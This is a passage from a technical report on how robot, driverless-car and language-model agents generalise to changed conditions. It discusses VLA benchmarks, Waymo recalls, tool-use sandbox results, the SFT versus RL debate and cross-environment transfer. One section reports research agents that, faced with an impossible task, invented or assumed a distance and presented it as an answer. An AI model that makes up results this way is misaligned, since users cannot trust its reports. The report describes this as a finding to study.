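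They do fit a simple explanation, though. A policy can ignore new wallpaper, but it has to move differently when the camera or the arm starts somewhere else, and demonstrations from a single viewpoint don't show how. Pretraining on web images has probably taught these models to recognise a bowl in many kinds of light, but it hasn't taught them where to move the arm when the camera has moved.

An average over the seven changes can hide a near-complete failure in one of them. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a model that ranked fourth of fourteen overall, with an average success rate of about 70%. One part of the model rewrites the user's request before another part chooses the movements, so new wording has little effect. But when the camera moved, the model's success rate fell by 78.8 points to 9.8%.

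Good results with reworded instructions can also be misleading, because a model can ignore the instruction if the scene makes the task obvious. In the Goal part of LIBERO, all the tasks share one scene, so the robot has to use the instruction. There, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 53.2% of attempts after the wording changed, compared with 80.5% to 99.0% in the other three parts. This supports the suspicion about instructions raised in *LIBERO-PRO*.

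But the newer models succeed in 80% or more of the changed scenes, so "memorisation" is too strong a word for them. *ΔWAM* and *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* both report a score of about 85% for π0.5 in their comparisons. These models seem to have learned a real skill, but one that depends on a particular view of the table.

### New objects

Black and colleagues also tested whether π0.5 could pick up a named object and put it away. Each scene contained five objects, and the named one was farther from the robot than the others, so a model that could not follow the request would pick the right object only about 20% of the time. One set of trials used kinds of object that were not in the training data, including a funnel, a pill bottle and safety goggles.

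Physical Intelligence's announcement gives the success rates for models trained without some of the data. The two columns come from different tasks, so only numbers in the same column can be compared.

| Training data | Familiar kinds of object (%) | New kinds of object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83 | 94 |
| Without web data | 82 | 74 |
| Without laboratory data from other robots | 67 | 49 |
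| Without stationary robots in other homes | 57 | 31 |

Removing the web data made almost no difference with familiar objects but lowered performance by 20 points with new ones, probably because the web data show what a funnel looks like, even though no robot in the recordings had held one. Recordings from other robots mattered with both familiar and new objects. Without those from stationary robots in other homes, the model chose the requested new object only 33% of the time. When it chose correctly, it nearly always put the object away, so most of its failures came from misidentifying the object rather than from grasping it badly.

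General knowledge alone was not enough to choose subtasks well. When Black and colleagues used GPT-4 to choose them, with no training on robot data, it did worse than every other method they compared, including a version of π0.5 that did not output subtasks. GPT-4 was two years old at the time, so a current model might do better. A human expert choosing the subtasks did slightly worse than π0.5, which suggests that part of the skill is knowing which commands this robot carries out well.

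### New skills

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe a successor in *π0.7*. They acknowledge that earlier VLAs could not solve new tasks and often struggled even with instructions they had trained on. π0.7 has about five billion parameters and trains on a wider range of material, including failed attempts. Each recording carries labels for its speed, its quality and any mistakes, so the model can learn from a bad attempt without copying it. At test time, the user asks for high quality and no mistakes. The model can also receive a generated picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

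In four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data, π0.7 followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than π0.5 did. These trials again tested mostly familiar skills in new places.

The air fryer is a better test of a new skill. No training task involved loading a sweet potato into one, so a person coached the robot aloud, one step at a time. The person works out what the task requires, and the model supplies movements it has already learned from other tasks, such as grasping and opening. Ai and colleagues can then use the coaching to train the part of the model that chooses subtasks, after which the robot does the job without help. By then it has trained on the task, so this is no longer zero-shot transfer.

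In another test, a pair of heavy industrial arms had to fold a T-shirt. The training data contained laundry folding by other robots but none by this one, whose arms are longer, are positioned differently and have to move differently. The robot did about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts at controlling it. This counts as a far shift because a different body changes the interface, although the model's training data included many shirts.

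Another pair of tests resembles the moved coin in CoinRun. In the training data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and they moved food from the fridge to the microwave but never back. Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse in both cases, and π0.7 did much better than its predecessors. Unlike the CoinRun agent, it was given instructions, and the improvement suggests that instructions can override a habit from training if the model has learned to follow them.

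Ai and colleagues say their training data is so broad that it is hard to quantify how new an instruction is, so they wrote some deliberately odd ones, such as a request for an object someone would use to eat soup.

### Cars within a fixed service area

*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) reports that the company's driverless cars have covered nearly 200 million miles on public roads. Most of those miles are probably ordinary driving in cities where Waymo already operates, so they mainly test new draws from familiar conditions. Waymo describes its system as "Level 4", which means that it needs no human driver but works only in specific areas or conditions, according to a note in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The company therefore decides which shifts its cars are exposed to.

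For a driverless car, entering a new city would be the closest equivalent to putting a robot in a new home. Waymo says its simulator helps it expand to more places, but it does not report how much new data, mapping or retraining each city requires. We therefore can't infer much from the number of cities it serves about how well an unchanged system would transfer.

A driverless car can also send a question to a remote worker when its confidence is low. This is a sensible way to handle unfamiliar situations, and unlike the agent in the guessing game, the car at least detects that it needs help. But the arrangement works only if few cars need help at once.

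On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Some cars asked for confirmation first, and a surge of these requests created a backlog. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported cars stopping in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo acknowledged that the delays added to congestion and paused the service.

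Suppose the remote staff can answer ten requests a minute. At five requests a minute nobody waits long, but at fifteen the queue grows by five a minute, and after an hour 300 cars are waiting. Waymo's checks had worked in smaller power cuts, so one dark traffic light was in range for each car, but the number of lights dark at once was out of range for the service as a whole. A test of a single car would not have revealed the problem. A commentary by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that remote assistance that treats every car separately may struggle to clear such a jam.

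We also can't calculate a success rate from the figure of 7,000 crossings, because Waymo does not say how many lights cars got stuck at or how many of the crossings needed a human answer.

### School buses and the search for a cause

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is showing its red lights and stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo traces the fault to its software release of 20 August 2025, so an unfamiliar situation was probably not the cause.

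Waymo's system already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus could classify itself as obstructing the bus and start moving to get out of its way. The new policy was worse than the old one in this situation, although the buses and streets had not changed. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and it installed a correction between 5 and 17 November.

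The incidents continued. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, which had recorded 19 cases. Five of them happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates, though some of the cars in those five cases may still have been running the old software.

According to the NTSB's preliminary account, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote worker a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. The car made the same mistake as the cars in the recall, but only after its system had flagged the situation as uncertain and a person had given the wrong answer. Correct answers have presumably prevented mistakes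 by the system in other cases, but such cases seldom reach the public record.

### Floods, roadworks and simulated elephants

Two Waymo recalls involve conditions that look more like genuine shifts. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026), Waymo reports that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane that could be impassable. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (July 2026) concerns cars that might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Waymo says this may happen because the car fails to recognise the zone or gives too much weight to avoiding some other hazard.

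Failing to recognise a construction zone could well be a failure to generalise. The flood is different, because the car detected the water and then responded wrongly. If the training data included many flooded city streets and no flooded freeways, road type did not vary among the flooded examples. If the data included both, the car had learned the wrong behaviour. Waymo does not publish its training distribution, so outsiders can't tell these explanations apart.

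Waymo prepares for rare events mainly by generating them in simulation. Its simulator builds on Genie 3, the world model that also supplied new worlds for SIMA 2, and adds simulated readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. An engineer can change the weather or the layout of a road, replay a recorded drive with a different decision, or describe a new scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in it.

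This makes it much easier to vary things that hardly ever occur on the road, although an engineer still has to think of asking for them. Waymo published its examples in February 2026 without test results and did not say how much the driving system learns from such scenes, as opposed to only being tested in them. The flood recall followed three months later. It concerned faster roads rather than suburban streets, so it does not contradict the examples, but being able to generate a flood evidently did not ensure that the cars would handle every kind of flood.

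Real encounters with rare events are too few to show how reliably a fleet handles them. If a fleet has encountered some event 30 times and handled it correctly every time, its true failure rate for that event could still be as high as 9.5%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 encounters without a failure, and ordinary miles don't count towards that total.

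## Language-model agents when tools and feedback change

A *language-model agent* acts by writing text. It receives a request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and its required inputs. The model writes a *tool call*, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its inputs. A separate program runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model reads everything so far, then writes another call or a final answer. Its policy is π(a_t | h_t), where a_t is the next call or answer and the history h_t contains the request and all earlier calls and results.

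In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a small test system with 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing. One request gives a phone number and asks where the place is. No tool turns a phone number into coordinates, so the agent first calls a tool that returns the place's name, then gives that name to another that returns the coordinates.

The second tool might instead get a new name, return its result in a different format, or reply with an error message that names a replacement. The task is still the same, and the agent's context contains everything it needs to adapt. But if the tool always worked and kept the same name in training, the agent has never seen its name or reliability vary. An unfamiliar phone number is a smaller change, because it is only a new draw from a factor that did vary in training.

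### A sandbox with four tiers of change

Lv and colleagues replaced the names and phone numbers in their database with random strings so that the model couldn't answer from memory. They made 6,050 training and 880 test samples from separate parts of the database, with tasks of one to six steps. They then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. One learned by *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example runs. The other learned by reinforcement learning (RL), with 80% of the reward for a correct answer and 20% for the right format. With the tools unchanged, the untrained model answered 29.3% of the test questions correctly, the SFT version 82.3% and the RL version 91.4%.

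The changes fall into four tiers. Perception covers the wording of requests and tools, interaction covers what the tools return, and reasoning covers what the tools do and in what order. Internalisation covers tasks that can't be done and a move to another subject. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the end of training. For changes that affect one tool, Lv and colleagues tested two or three tools separately, and the table shows the average.

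| Tier | Change | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Perception | Irrelevant text surrounds the request | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| | A tool gets a synonymous name | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| | A tool gets a random code as its name | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| | A tool keeps its name but loses its old function | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Interaction | Results arrive in a looser format | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| | A tool returns nothing | 55.2 | 62.5 |
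| | A tool fails and the error names a replacement | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Reasoning | A price tool applies a different discount | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| | The tools work in reverse order | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Internalisation | The same structure, but for medical registration | 59.2 | 87.8 |

RL generalised better than SFT when the documentation or an error message contained the necessary instructions. In one case, the distance tool returned a message that it now required "mode=3" instead of "mode=2". The RL agent repeated the call with the new value, while the SFT agent invented a meaning for mode 3 and started looking up a phone number.

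SFT also seems to have removed the model's existing ability to abandon a failed tool. Lv and colleagues score how quickly an agent gives up on a tool that has failed, with 1 for switching immediately and lower scores for repeating the failed call. When the error message named a replacement, the untrained model averaged 0.90 over the three tools, the SFT version 0.21 and the RL version 0.99. The SFT version still answered far more questions correctly than the untrained one, despite being worse at noticing that something had gone wrong.

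RL does not always outperform SFT. Irrelevant text in the request lowered the RL version's score by 30 percentage points and the SFT version's by only 7. Which method does better depends on what changes, as in Wibowo and colleagues' gridworlds.

### Reversed tools and impossible tasks

Both versions lost more than half of their accuracy when the tools worked in reverse order. In training, three of the tools formed a one-way ring: a name gave coordinates, coordinates gave a phone number, and a phone number gave a name. The test reversed the ring, so a name gave a phone number directly, but getting from a name to coordinates took two calls. The documentation described the new order, yet both agents often behaved as if the old one still applied. The SFT accuracy figure may be unstable, because 200 training steps earlier the same model had scored only 15.1% on this test.

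Both versions also failed to refuse some impossible tasks. When the distance tool was unavailable and had no substitute, the SFT agent claimed to have calculated a distance of 10,343.2 metres. In one such case, the RL agent acknowledged the error but then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres and gave that as its answer. In another case it correctly refused. When a question omitted the place's name, the SFT agent answered with a word copied from the question.

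The training data probably explain much of this pattern. The SFT demonstrations contained only successful calls, so a policy could fit them equally well whether or not it read error messages. During RL, the agent received an error code when one of its own calls failed, so it could earn more reward by recovering. But every training question had an answer, so neither method trained the agent to refuse.

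Lv and colleagues repeated many of the tests after replacing the simulated distance tool with a commercial mapping service and retraining both versions. The patterns were the same, so they don't come only from using a simulated tool.

### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) had made the contrast between SFT and RL famous in an earlier paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model that handles images and text on two tasks. In the first, a card game, the player combines four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in testing. In the second, the model navigated real streets, using compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative ones such as "slightly left" in testing. The prompt stated the new rule in each case.

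Chu and colleagues first gave the model some SFT to stabilise the format of its answers, then continued with either RL or more SFT. The table shows the percentage of card games solved and the percentage of individual navigation steps that were correct, both under the new rules.

| Task | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
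| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

RL improved performance under the new rule in all four cases, and SFT reduced it. But the gains in the card game are small, and a model that solves 15% of the games has hardly mastered the new rule. Choosing at random from a handful of permitted directions should score higher than 1.3%, so the model was probably still answering with compass points.

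Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT on the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", their models failed when the prompt asked for numbers instead. They then built a fake version of the puzzle, where the prompt asked for numbers but the program accepted only the old words. The models did almost as well there as in training. They could still solve the puzzle, but were ignoring the part of the prompt that had never changed during training.

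The remedy closely resembled domain randomisation. For each training example, Lin and colleagues replaced the four commands with random words and stated in the prompt what each one meant, so a model that ignored the prompt could no longer fit the data. Success with unfamiliar commands rose markedly, while success in the fake puzzle fell sharply, as it should if the model now follows the prompt.

Random commands did not teach the models to solve harder puzzles, such as larger grids with two boxes. Training on demonstrations with written-out reasoning helped with those. With both changes, SFT matched or beat the RL baselines. But the reasoning came from another model that had been through RL on the training tasks, so the result shows that imitation can pass on much of what a model learns through RL, not that developers can do without RL altogether.

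The amount of data matters too. RL generates many attempts at each question, whereas SFT often uses a single demonstration. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes*", report that SFT generalised as well as RL when they matched the total number of attempts, and better when they also mixed several sources of data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that the conditions behind the original claim vary a lot between studies, and that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) still accepts that RL generalises better in models that handle images and text, and tries to narrow the gap by filtering the training data.

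On balance, "SFT memorises" fairly describes what SFT does with narrow demonstrations, which are common, but it is too strong as a claim about the algorithm itself.

### Randomising what the tools return

Lv and colleagues extended the same idea from the wording of instructions to the whole exchange with the tools. Their method, Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning, replaces a share α of the clean training data with altered copies:

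$$\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{PAFT}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{clean}}\;\cup\;\alpha\,\mathcal{G}(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{clean}})$$

Here 𝒟_clean is the set of ordinary demonstrations and 𝒢 is the procedure that alters them. Choosing 𝒢 is like choosing the distribution of simulator parameters in domain randomisation. But SFT has no reward to show which response is right, so each altered demonstration must also contain the correct response.

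The procedure makes three kinds of changes. It inserts unexpected feedback, such as a notice that a tool is obsolete, followed by a corrected call. It inserts a fatal error with no alternative tool, followed by a refusal. It also rewrites tool names and documentation with synonyms and small insertions. The default α is 0.3, and raising it to 0.4 made the results slightly worse.

Lv and colleagues then trained some models with all three alterations and others with only one. The table shows the results after 800 training steps. The first two columns of numbers give the percentage change in accuracy compared with unchanged tools. For example, −50.4 means that accuracy fell by about half, from 82.3% to 40.8%.

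| Alterations in the training data | Tool loses its old function (%) | Error names a replacement (%) | Correct refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4 | −45.3 | 0.2 |
| Unexpected feedback only | −30.1 | −3.2 | 1.7 |
| Impossible tasks only | −38.9 | −36.5 | 99.2 |
| Renamed tools only | −14.9 | −34.2 | 2.1 |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | 99.6 |

Each alteration mainly fixed the kind of failure it resembled. Training on impossible tasks taught the model to refuse them almost every time, but it still handled redirected tools badly, although both situations begin with an error message. Training on unexpected feedback taught the model to look for another tool, but it almost never stopped when there wasn't one. Every alteration improved results in every category at least a little, but the gains outside its own category were usually small. Robot arms trained with many frictions and a fixed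 camera have the same limitation.

The model with all three alterations kept about 95% of its normal accuracy on the solvable tasks in the table, so learning to refuse doesn't seem to have made it refuse many tasks it could do.

The 45.3% loss without alterations is larger than the 21% to 41% losses in the paper's detailed results for the same test, so the improvement there may be somewhat overstated. The paper also reports that the method repairs much of the damage from reversed tools, but this is not clearly established, because the comparison's figures for ordinary SFT match the paper's results for the medical tasks rather than those for reversed tools.

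### How new were the altered tests?

Lv and colleagues kept the test set's variation patterns out of training and generated the training alterations automatically, without reference to the types of variation in the test. The kinds of change are still nearly the same. Redirected tools are one of their examples of altered feedback in training and also the test in the second column. Fatal errors with no alternative tool appear in both training and test. The 99.6% refusal rate is therefore best understood as performance on new draws from a training distribution that now includes fatal errors. Questions with missing information would have been a stronger test, because the agent would have to recognise a different reason for refusing.

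A harder test kept a tool's old name but gave it a description that ruled out its old use. In training, the rewritten names and descriptions had still referred to the same functions. Training with renaming alone cut the loss from 50.4% to 14.9%, probably because a model that can't rely on names has to read the descriptions. This is some evidence that the training transfers beyond the exact kinds of change it included.

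The rows with a single alteration also test how well models handle kinds of change left out of their training. The model trained only on unexpected feedback had never seen an impossible task, and its refusal rate was just 1.7%, so the training did little to prepare it for such tasks. A developer who uses this method can expect good coverage of the failures she includes in training, but much less help with other kinds.

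### What "unseen" means in a held-out split

The same question about what is really new applies to ordinary benchmarks. ALFWorld, one of the most widely used, is a text simulation of household chores with six types of task, such as cleaning or heating an object and then putting it somewhere. Its official "unseen" test uses the same six types of task in rooms that were not in the training data.

In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld using RL with a small penalty for any step that produced an observation the agent had already received in that episode. The penalty discourages loops, such as walking back and forth between the fridge and the microwave. Over 128 episodes in each setting, the agent succeeded in 95.3% in familiar rooms and 94.5% in unseen ones, a difference of one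 episode. A comparison agent without the penalty fell from 89.1% to 82.8%. These are single runs, but they suggest that an unseen room is a near shift and that a well-trained agent may lose almost no performance there.

Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, argue that official test sets like this one stay close to the training tasks. When they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B on all six task types, it succeeded in 94.1% of episodes in the official unseen rooms. They then trained only on the easier types and tested on the harder ones, in the same simulated world with the same commands.

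| Model | Types seen in training (%) | Types held out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 98.6 | 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 86.3 | 21.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 98.6 | 23.0 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 61.6 | 1.6 |

An agent that has learned to clean objects may now have to heat one. This report counts that as a new task family because the type of goal is new, although the rooms and most of the individual actions are familiar. Part of the drop occurs because the held-out tasks are harder, not just because they are new. But the tasks were not beyond these models. Ferraz and colleagues also trained versions with two recorded runs of similar tasks in the prompt. When given expert runs of the held-out types at test time, these versions succeeded in 73.8% to 91.8% of the same tasks without further changes to their weights.

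That help makes the test easier, because the agent now has examples of the new task. More surprisingly, giving Ministral a record of its own 61 first attempts, all of which had failed, substantially improved the second attempts of the version trained to use past runs. The same approach made performance worse in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, so learning from failure in this way is not yet dependable.

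### Whether larger models would do better

The models in these experiments are small by the standards of 2026. Dupty and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may fail less often, which seems likely for some of the changes. If a model has trained with thousands of different tools, tool names varied during its training, so an unfamiliar name is close to another sample from the training distribution. Renaming a tool would then be a poor test of how the model handles a far shift.

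Increasing model size alone is less likely to solve the problem of impossible tasks. If training rewards answers and every training task has one, a larger model has no more incentive to refuse than a smaller one, though it may have learned to admit failure in earlier training. Adding impossible tasks to the training set addresses the cause directly, and in Lv and colleagues' sandbox this required changing only the demonstrations.

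## Language-model agents moved to new environments

An agent that moves from an online shop to a simulated kitchen faces a new task family, because its goals, its commands and the kinds of text it reads all change at once. Renaming a tool, by contrast, leaves the agent's task the same. Moves to new task families are hard to avoid, because developers can train an agent in only a limited number of environments and users will use it in others.

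### The transfer matrix

To measure this kind of transfer, researchers start from one model, train a separate copy of it in each environment and test every copy in all of them. The results form a *transfer matrix*, with a row for each training environment and a column for each test environment. The change in each cell is

$$\Delta_{ij}=S(\pi_i,j)-S(\pi_0,j)$$

where S(π, j) is the score of policy π in environment j, π₀ is the starting model and πᵢ is the copy trained in environment i.

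The starting model's score helps distinguish failed transfer from forgetting. Suppose a model scores 30% in the kitchen, and training in the shop then raises its shopping score to 90%. If it still scores 30% in the kitchen, the training has *failed to transfer*. If it now scores 10% there, it has lost an ability it had before, which is called *forgetting*. *TSRL* (2026), a paper on training agents on a series of tasks, measures forgetting with the same before-and-after difference, applied to tasks on which the developer wants to preserve performance. Mixing in some practice on the old tasks may prevent forgetting, but it won't help with an environment the agent never knew. An unchanged kitchen score can also result from gains on some tasks offsetting losses on others.

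Two papers report such matrices for agents trained with RL, using seven text environments between them. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, found small gains in most of the environments an agent had not trained in. But Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found losses in nearly all of the environments an agent had not trained in.

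| Environment | What the agent does | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Searches an online shop for a product that fits a request | Both |
| ALFWorld | Does household chores | Both |
| SearchQA | Answers questions with a search engine | Xi and colleagues |
| TextCraft | Collects materials and crafts Minecraft items | Xi and colleagues |
| BabyAI | Moves through a small grid world and handles objects | Xi and colleagues |
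| Sokoban | Pushes a box to a target on a grid | Liu and colleagues |
| SciWorld (ScienceWorld) | Carries out experiments in a laboratory | Liu and colleagues |

Both papers use GRPO, a common RL algorithm for language models. The agent makes eight attempts at the same task, and training reinforces those with above-average reward for the group. If two attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and six fail with 0, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that task, so the model has to succeed occasionally before training can improve it.

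### From easy tasks to hard ones

Xi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They first tested transfer within a single environment. They labelled each task easy or hard according to how well the untrained 7B model did on it, then trained on one group and tested on both. The table shows the 7B model's scores on the hard tasks.

| Environment | Untrained | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
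|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

In WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI, training on easy tasks brought more than 90% of the improvement that training on hard tasks did. In these environments, the untrained model probably needed mostly to learn which commands work, what the replies mean and when to stop, and easy tasks teach this as well as hard ones. In SearchQA and TextCraft, easy tasks taught the model less of what it learned from hard ones.

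Xi and colleagues' ALFWorld result seems to conflict with that of Ferraz and colleagues, whose agents did badly on harder ALFWorld tasks after training on easier ones, but the two studies split the tasks differently. Ferraz and colleagues held out whole types of task, whereas Xi and colleagues split the tasks by difficulty, so their easy half probably included examples of most types. Ferraz and colleagues also trained by imitation, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference in results comes from the split.

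### Large gains at home and small ones elsewhere

The next table is the transfer matrix for the 7B model. WebShop and BabyAI can give partial credit, so the numbers are average scores rather than pure success rates.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
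| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Each agent gained between 14.9 and 65.4 points in the environment it trained in. In the other four environments, the average change ranged from −3.2 points for the agent trained in BabyAI to +6.7 for the one trained in TextCraft. Averaged over all five agents, the gain was 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 in the others.

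Fifteen of the 20 scores in unfamiliar environments rose, but much of the average gain came from BabyAI, where scores rose by 5.9 to 13.3 points whatever the agent had trained on. Without BabyAI, the average gain is about 1.7 points. Xi and colleagues suggest that skills carry over easily to BabyAI and TextCraft because these environments need little background knowledge. BabyAI also lists the valid actions at every step. ALFWorld gives much less help, answering every invalid command with "Nothing happens", and only two of the four agents trained elsewhere improved there.

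*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) studies agents that keep a memory of past tasks instead of only changing their weights. The test environment also had a strong influence on these agents' success. Memory gathered in any of three other environments raised success on SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix, and lowered it in AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps.

Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, the largest gain from one environment to another. In one example, the untrained model pasted the shopper's whole request into the search bar and got a page of irrelevant products. The agent trained in SearchQA searched for the key details and picked the right item. The two tasks have different goals, but a good search query helps in both.

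Training in BabyAI, by contrast, cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent coming to depend on BabyAI's list of valid actions and struggling without it. If so, the agent learned a habit that always worked in training, like the CoinRun agent that ran to the right. But the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, so dependence on the list can't fully explain the drop. The scores average eight attempts at each task, which reduces the noise in testing but doesn't show how much the result would change if the training were repeated.

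### One environment after another

Xi and colleagues also trained each 7B agent further in a second environment, which gave 20 ordered pairs of environments. Forgetting was mild, with the score in the first environment falling by 2.0 points on average. The WebShop agent, for example, scored 86.5 in WebShop before training in TextCraft and 86.3 after. The largest loss was 9.3 points, in TextCraft after training in SearchQA.

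They also say that these agents matched or exceeded agents trained only in the second environment. In their detailed results, however, the agent with two rounds of training scored lower in 15 of the 20 pairs, and 2.3 points lower on average across all 20. Earlier training elsewhere therefore did little harm but gave the agents no general advantage in the end.

A second training environment hardly improved transfer to the others. Agents trained in two environments gained an average of 3.8 points over the untrained model in the three environments they had not trained in, compared with 3.4 points after training in one. The order of training could matter a lot in individual cases. An agent trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 in TextCraft, while one trained in the reverse order scored 25.0.

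Finally, they trained agents in all five environments, either one after another or on a shuffled mixture. Both methods reached about the same performance, though agents trained on one environment at a time forgot somewhat more in ALFWorld and SearchQA. A developer who knows all the environments in advance can therefore train one model for them. This experiment could not test transfer to a new environment, because the agents had trained in all five.

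Other work casts doubt on whether RL protects old skills. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) trained vision-language models on a series of reasoning tasks and found that RL still caused serious forgetting.

### Losses in other environments

Liu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that at first almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld. Because a score near zero can't fall and GRPO would have few successes to reinforce, they prepared two starting models. They trained the first with 20 steps of RL in WebShop, and the second with SFT on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and the model's own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained copies of both models for 150 steps, each in a single environment, and repeated every run with three random seeds. The table gives success rates in per cent.

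| Starting model | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| | ALFWorld | 73.0 | 15.2 | 14.0 | Not given |
| | WebShop | 10.8 | 58.0 | 12.8 | Not given |
| | Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | 48.5 | Not given |
| Second | None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| | ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| | WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
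| | Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| | SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Success fell in 16 of the 18 tests outside the training environment, by 9.5 points on average for the first starting model and 4.4 for the second. Much of this drop came from forgetting recently learned skills. The first model had learned to use WebShop in its 20 preparatory steps, and training in ALFWorld or Sokoban then cut its WebShop success by more than half. But its Sokoban score barely changed after training in ALFWorld or WebShop, which is a failure to transfer.

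### Why the two papers disagree

The choice of test environments explains part of the disagreement. BabyAI and TextCraft account for about 86% of the total gain that Xi and colleagues' 7B agents made in unfamiliar environments, and Liu and colleagues used neither.

But the papers' results also differ when the environments are the same. Training in ALFWorld raised the WebShop score of Xi and colleagues' 7B model by 5.7 points, but lowered the scores of Liu and colleagues' two models by 19.2 and 7.8. Training in WebShop lowered the ALFWorld scores of all three models, by 2.4, 15.0 and 4.9 points respectively. Scoring may explain some of the difference, because Xi and colleagues give partial credit for buying nearly the right product, which a strict success rate would count as a failure.

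The difference in starting models is probably another reason. Xi and colleagues began with models as their developer had released them, while Liu and colleagues began with models that had just received extra training in some of the test environments. Skills learned in a short, recent course of training may be easier to lose.

The model family can matter too. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model and a Gemma 3 model on identical mathematics data, and their scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. Xi and colleagues used Qwen and Liu and colleagues used Llama, so it is not surprising that their results differ in sign. No experiment has varied the model, the starting point and the environments one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

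### Which training environments did the least damage

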